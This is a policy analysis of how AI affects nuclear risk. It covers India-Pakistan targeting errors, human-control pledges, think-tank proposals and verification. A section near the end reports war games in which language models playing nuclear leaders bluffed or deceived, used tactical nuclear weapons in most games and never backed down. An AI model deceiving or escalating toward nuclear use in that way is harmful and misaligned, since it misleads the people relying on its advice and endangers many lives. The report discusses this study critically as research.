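Another calculation with invented numbers suggests how much the quality of review matters. Suppose a military strikes 100 targets, 6% of them are mislabeled, and 5% of the mislabeled targets are part of a nuclear force. Without review, the chance of striking at least one nuclear target is about 26%. That chance falls to about 6% if reviewers catch 80% of the errors, but only to about 21% if they catch 20%, even though a person approves every strike in both cases.

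The last problem is that neither government wants to reveal how its targeting software works or how often it fails, so outsiders cannot audit it. After a mistaken strike, the attacker would struggle to prove that software was at fault, and its rival would have little reason to believe that claim.

### From a wrong label to a nuclear alert

The hypothetical path below puts these dangers in order. No public evidence suggests that anything like it happened in May 2025. India is the attacker because more is known about its software, but the roles could be reversed.

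| Step | Who could stop it |
|---|---|
| 1. An Indian archive lists a Pakistani site as a conventional rocket battery, although dual-capable launchers have since moved in. | Staff who recheck old records before a crisis |
| 2. Software matches drone and radar data to the old record and recommends the site as a target. | An analyst who checks a separate source |
| 3. An officer approves the strike after a few seconds. | The officer, or a senior commander if the rules require a second approval |
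| 4. Missiles destroy several launchers. | Nobody, once the missiles are in flight |
| 5. Pakistani commanders suspect that India is hunting their nuclear forces. | Indian officers who call to explain, and Pakistani officers who consider that it may be a mistake |
| 6. Pakistan disperses its remaining launchers and puts its nuclear forces on alert. | Pakistan's political leaders, who could wait for more evidence |

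The first three chances to stop the sequence are the best, because India could take them without Pakistan's cooperation. The April article proposes regular audits of archived targets and mandatory checks against several sources for any site that might be civilian or dual-capable. These measures take time, and some targets would escape.

After the strike, Pakistan's response depends on whether it believes India's explanation. Even a government that had begun a disarming attack would call to say it had made a mistake. The author therefore suggests that the two countries agree beforehand on which kinds of target are especially sensitive. But Pakistan may not want to say which of its launchers have a nuclear role, since that would help India find them and would remove an ambiguity that may deter attacks on all of them.

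### Khan and Sethi on what to do

Sahar Khan was deputy director of Stimson's South Asia Program from 2023 to 2025. After leaving, she wrote *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026) for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Khan argues that AI can affect nuclear stability without entering nuclear command, a view SIPRI shares. Leaders need only believe that a rival's sensors can find their airbases, command centres or missile units.

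In her account, drones also make attribution harder. Incidents along the border are now routine, and it can be unclear who launched a drone or from where, especially if a militant group is involved. In peacetime this ambiguity lets governments deny responsibility and avoid a confrontation, but during a crisis a government might blame the wrong party while automated air defences are already firing.

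Khan thinks India and Pakistan can reduce these risks without a broad arms control treaty. She proposes that they:

- publicly reaffirm that humans will control any nuclear launch;
- open a dedicated channel for drone incidents, with procedures for working out quickly what was spoofed or misidentified;
- require a second confirmation before automated air defences widen their list of targets during an unclear alert;
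- agree informally not to mount cyberattacks on systems close to nuclear command.

The first would be the easiest because neither government supports autonomous nuclear decisions, but it would change little for the same reason. The second confirmation is more useful, and either military could adopt it alone, but a real attack might get through during the pause. A ban on cyberattacks near nuclear command would require each side to know roughly which systems the other means, and neither will want to provide a list.

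*How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026), written for the same network by a fellow at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, considers nuclear-armed states in general and is somewhat more reassuring. Sethi accepts that AI may threaten command systems, shorten the time for decisions, make states more fearful for their second-strike forces and make rivals seem more capable than they are. But she argues that no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, so the possibility of retaliation continues to deter.

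This reasoning restrains the attacker more than it reassures the defender. Suppose both sides believe that a first strike has a 90% chance of destroying all the defender's weapons. The 10% chance of nuclear retaliation should be enough to deter the attacker, but the defender, facing a 90% chance of losing its deterrent, may still put its forces on alert or plan to use them early. Khan's worry about nervous leaders can therefore be right even if Sethi is right that a disarming strike would be a reckless gamble.

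Sethi recommends seven steps that states could take on their own. The most specific is to keep launch systems physically disconnected from early-warning and decision-support software. She would also consider barring AI from drafting the options leaders choose between, and would add more points at which people can slow the process down. She cites President Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade in 1962, which gave both sides time to find a political solution. She sometimes stretches the term AI, for example by including quantum computers that could break encryption.

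### Earlier warnings and existing agreements

In 1988, before India or Pakistan had declared a nuclear arsenal, India warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that new sensors and computers could leave command systems "increasingly automated". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020) is a SIPRI volume of essays on the subject, based on a 2019 workshop in Colombo. One contributor, Saima Aman Sial of Pakistan, had been a visiting fellow at Stimson.

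The contributors found few military uses of AI in either country and did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the foreseeable future. They worried more about false alarms from immature warning systems, and that a rival might mistake autonomous weapons near disputed borders for preparations to attack. Their finding that the two militaries used little AI is now out of date. India had installed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its border with Pakistan by October 2023, according to South Asian Voices (2024), and Sahni's account of 2025 describes the use of AI in combat.

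Their proposals are less dated because few have been carried out. They included centres for exchanging nuclear warnings, an agreement on naval incidents and a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine and AI. Several contributors wanted China to take part. India arms itself partly against China, so an agreement with Pakistan alone would not address one of India's main reasons for adopting military AI.

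India and Pakistan already have some confidence-building measures. South Asian Voices' *Enhancing Deterrence Stability on the Subcontinent* lists a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear weapons accidents. The negotiators of the 1988 agreement had reactors and fuel plants in mind, so it offers little protection to mobile missile launchers, but it does provide a precedent for putting certain targets off limits.

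### How much of the danger comes from AI

The main events of May 2025 would probably have happened without AI. The Pahalgam attack and India's decision to retaliate did not depend on it, and both countries already had the missiles, aircraft and drones. Without AI, the Indian army might have found Pakistani guns more slowly, and air defences might have stopped fewer drones. This might not have made the conflict safer, because more drones getting through could have meant more casualties and more pressure to retaliate.

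Political choices explain more of the escalation than AI does. Chatham House's *After India's missile strikes on Pakistan* (2025) attributed the escalation to domestic pressure on both governments and Washington's limited interest in getting involved. India has since declared that it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, which makes it harder for its leaders to delay a response. In *Escalation Risks Rising?*, Ganguly and Warren (2025) think India probably concluded that next time it must hit military targets from the start. That would increase the risk of miscalculation regardless of the software used to choose the targets.

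Stimson's Elizabeth Threlkeld also sees the danger shifting from deliberate escalation towards accidents. In an essay quoted in Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn*, she expects deeper strikes and shorter timelines. AI could make both worse. If India opens the next conflict by attacking military sites across Pakistan, its targeting software will have to distinguish conventional launchers from nuclear-capable ones on the first day, when officers have the least time to check the results.

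## Human control of nuclear decisions: Stimson, SIPRI, CNAS and others

Most nuclear-armed states have now said that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. SIPRI counted just over half of the nine in June 2025. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* listed statements from seven, all except Israel and North Korea. The statements differ in wording, and some cover warning centres and advisers while others cover only the launch itself.

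### What governments have promised since 2022

The broadest American promise is in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had used similar language two months earlier in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Shanahan points out that this paper does not mention AI. He also found that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI repeated the nuclear commitment, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

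On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law the following month, US policy is that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

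| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, in general terms |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not in this principle |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decision, "in all cases" | Yes, in general terms |
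| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | No, and it does not name nuclear weapons |

Other governments have been less specific. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. It has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse that principle.

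The latest understanding came from the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one participant's account. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September the two leaders had also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

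Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration at Shenzhen. They said nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the text set no ambitious goals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February.

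All of these are political statements except Section 1638, a law that binds only the United States. That is probably why Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have disavowed launch by algorithm without formally renouncing it.

### What a promise about the launch leaves out

Suppose software classifies an object on a radar track, a second program merges the track with satellite data, and a language model writes the summary that reaches the president's advisers. Another tool ranks the response options and puts three at the top of the page. The president reads the page, considers the options and chooses one of the three. This satisfies the Biden-Xi statement because a person made the decision, even if the first program misclassified the object and the best option was ranked fourth.

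Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that overlook creative alternatives. Kennedy's naval blockade in 1962 was one such alternative. Even a leader who has firm control over the launch cannot choose an option they never see.

The American wording about "informing" the president covers this part of the process, but it is unclear what it requires. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons and requires a person to select the targets and authorise the attack. It is hard to apply to an intelligence summary, because an officer who checked the radar data behind the summary and one who simply forwarded it could both claim to have been in the loop. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*,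 the phrase in earlier decades meant that people verified and analysed the warning systems' output as well as giving approval. If software takes over the analysis, a person remains in the process but loses much of that earlier role.

The Pentagon's current uses of AI make this gap more important. In their 2026 reassessment, Scharre and Depp write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Work continues on some nuclear uses, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the recent war with Iran. These priorities are reassuring about automated launch but much less so about AI's influence on advice, because the same analysts and planning staffs would inform a president in a nuclear crisis. Scharre and Depp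 call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step and describe progress since their 2024 article as modest.

Shanahan focuses on the indirect route. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, from September 2026, he said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". He thinks the newest models increase automation bias and add a more insidious danger, which he calls "epistemic capture". He hoped the coming Trump-Xi meeting would begin to turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures. The two leaders agreed on the AI safety channel when they met later that month. The further principle that Bessent described came from their November meeting. It covers more kinds of weapons than the 2024 principle but is vaguer about each.

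### What Stimson, SIPRI and CNAS recommend

Stimson's publications make few direct recommendations on human control of nuclear decisions. The closest they come to a rule on launch decisions is in the 2019 volume with the UN, where Jennifer Spindel reports that the outside contributors agreed AI should probably not make them. The workshop proposals that Stimson's Melanie Sisson summarised concerned military AI in general. In her 2025 essay, Cindy Vestergaard lists nuclear command among the areas where human intervention matters most, but she does not say where to draw the line.

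The most practical proposals on Stimson's platforms come from South Asian Voices contributors who want better hotlines and stricter checks on targets. These proposals mostly concern conventional strikes that might hit nuclear forces. Sahar Khan's call for India and Pakistan to reaffirm human control of launches appeared elsewhere, after she left Stimson. None of these proposals is a position of the Stimson Center.

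SIPRI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have studied the question more systematically. In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Jacob Stokes and three colleagues examine how AI affects nuclear competition among the United States, China and Russia. SIPRI published two studies later that year. The June paper, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, covers military AI outside the nuclear forces. In the October paper, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) compare how states understand risk and human control.

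| | Scope | Method | Main risk | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson authors, 2019–2026 | Military AI, verification, South Asia | Workshop papers, essays, memos | Unreliable data; mistaken strikes on dual-capable forces | Trustworthy inspection data, hotlines, audits of targets |
| CNAS, February 2025 | United States, China, Russia | Synthesis of military and technical research | AI as a single point of failure, with weak human involvement | Eight steps for Washington, including criteria for human control |
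| SIPRI, June 2025 | Military AI outside nuclear systems | Conceptual analysis of escalation | Faster crises and threats to second-strike forces | Research on which risk-reduction measures would help |
| Su and colleagues, October 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Official statements, policy documents, scholarship | AI adopted faster than states can agree what human control means | Clearer terms, safety standards, small early agreements |

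CNAS offers the most useful test of a particular system. It asks what role people play, whether the system could become a single point of failure, and whether AI in that area favours attack or defence. A program that schedules maintenance would probably pass all three parts. A program that merges every warning feed could become a single point of failure even with a careful officer watching it. CNAS also recommends that the government develop policy and technical criteria for when and how to keep people involved in every nuclear-related process, not only the launch.

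CNAS's recommendation that Washington invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities is harder to reconcile with stability. The investment is meant to improve defence and give rivals less reason to attack those systems. More resilient satellites would do that, but Chinese officers might find it hard to tell a defensive cyber programme from preparations to disable their command network.

SIPRI's June paper better explains how a conventional operation can become a nuclear one. It distinguishes deliberate escalation, which a government intends, from inadvertent escalation, in which it unknowingly crosses a rival's threshold, and accidental escalation, which follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Keeping a person in control helps most with accidents and much less with inadvertent escalation, because a commander can approve a cyberattack on a satellite without knowing that the satellite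 also serves the other side's nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Pentagon plans to integrate its own nuclear and conventional command systems, which would give an adversary more chances to make that error.

Su and colleagues show that states define basic terms differently. In China, they write, NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas the American term also covers planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. Two governments could therefore sign a promise to keep people in control of NC3 and mean different things by it.

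Stimson contributes most on regional crises and inspection. CNAS concentrates on the three largest arsenals, and the SIPRI studies treat South Asia as one case among several. Perry World House relies on a Stimson paper, Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May*, for its account of the 2025 fighting. Other organisations cover command systems in more depth. For example, *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a Federation of American Scientists report, is devoted entirely to AI and the modernisation of American NC3.

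### Turning the promise into rules

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if security agreements turn the political principle into operational safeguards. The agreements would have to specify what people must do, what they must know and how anyone would detect a failure to comply.

In one of the most concrete proposals, Shanahan would require American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies that trace how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, with teams trying to make those systems fail. Disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if every office along the way passes it on. If an analyst uses a language model to condense 40 field reports and the next office rewrites the result,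 the disclosure may disappear before the assessment reaches a nuclear planner. And a president with six minutes to decide can do little with the knowledge that AI shaped the briefing. A rule settled beforehand would help more, such as a requirement that one channel of warning always reach the command centre without passing through AI.

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed a different approach in War on the Rocks in December 2024. They want states to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch and hold every system to it, whether or not a person is in the loop. A number would force governments to consider the whole system instead of its last step. It would also have to be very small. If each of nine states accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch per year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be

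1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 4.4%

Showing that a system meets the limit is even harder. Being 95% confident from operating experience alone that the annual rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Engineers would instead have to estimate the risk from the components, as they do for reactors, and that works only if they understand how the components interact.

Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) enterprise in a real crisis. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and 100 systems have 4,950 possible pairings, before counting the conventional networks that feed them. If he is right, any calculated probability of accidental launch would be falsely precise, though estimating the risk could still show designers which parts are weakest. He favors precaution, which means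 studying the systems, expecting surprises and prohibiting some uses outright if the combined effects look bad enough.

Agreements between rivals would also raise the problem of verification. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. They could do this without opening their command systems to inspection, and the list might show whether the governments fear the same things. The promised Shenzhen dialogue would be an obvious place to try this. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice.

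### Language models in simulated crises

There are few real nuclear crises to learn from. Su and colleagues note that this pushes developers of decision-support tools towards large language models, which learn from text of every kind. Several studies have therefore tested how such models behave in war games.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran one of the largest exercises of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence*, in early 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could bluff or deceive. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

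At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked the opponent than made it back down. No model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

That last result is the most relevant to decision support, because a model tested in calm conditions might give different advice in a crisis. The 95% figure is less informative, because twenty-one games among three models are a small sample and many of the games shared the same rules and prompts. Nuclear war in a game also has no consequences for a model, and without a human comparison group playing the same scenarios, the study could not show that the models were unusually aggressive. Newer models have since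 replaced all three.

A more basic objection is that the games do not resemble any known nuclear system. No government has said that it lets a general-purpose chatbot act as head of state. A decision-support tool would more likely summarise reports or compare options for a staff officer, with narrower instructions and other people checking its work. The simulations are therefore poor evidence about the probability of nuclear war, though they are reasonable evidence against assuming that a language model will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. A model without that reluctance could influence a leader even if its only role were to give advice.

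### The case for worrying less, and the case for automation

Some specialists think the debate exaggerates AI's likely role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to give up power over nuclear weapons. In China, operational authority over launches belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. Leaders' reluctance to give up this power is a good reason to expect pledges to keep humans in control of launches to hold. It is a weaker reason to expect leaders to refuse AI-written intelligence, since a leader who insists on making the final decision may still want faster briefings.

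Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that governments put avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgment first. Planning is a difficult case, however, because nuclear plans set the options from which a president chooses.

Michael Horowitz argues that confident states will adopt AI more cautiously. If so, AI's effect on stability is uncertain and will differ between countries. His argument also suggests a weakness in general pledges to keep people in control. A country with secure submarines gives up little by making such a pledge, while a country that fears losing its forces in the first minutes of a war has the most to gain from automation and the most reason to keep its options open.

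Shanahan fears that AI is advancing too quickly for the institutions around it. Perry World House considers that obstacle overstated, because militaries absorb technology slowly and an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. That argument is convincing for NC3 hardware, which takes many years to replace. But an intelligence office can start using a new commercial model within weeks, and Shanahan expects the trouble there.

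*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who threatens nuclear war may lose nerve at the last moment, and a rival who expects this may ignore the threat. Handing the launch to a machine removes the chance to back down, which makes the threat more believable. In a 2025 study, Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea through survey experiments with British members of parliament and members of the public, using a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. They found support for it but stressed that such a system would be extremely dangerous.

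The advantage of automating retaliation is probably narrow. Suppose a rival would gain 1 from an attack and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Any chance of retaliation above about 0.1% should deter it, so using a machine to raise that chance from 20% to 90% adds nothing. Automation helps only where a human-controlled threat is barely credible, such as a promise to risk one's own cities for a small and distant ally. The rival must also believe that the machine exists and that nobody can switch it off, which is hard to prove about software. Survey answers about an imaginary crisis are also weak evidence of how Russian or Chinese leaders would behave in a real one.

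Even a narrow advantage matters for diplomacy because, if Schwartz and Horowitz are right, a government losing a conventional war might want an automated launch, or might want its enemy to think it does. An unverifiable political pledge would do little to stop it. Supporters of launch pledges often treat them as easy promises because they assume no sensible government would want an automated launch.
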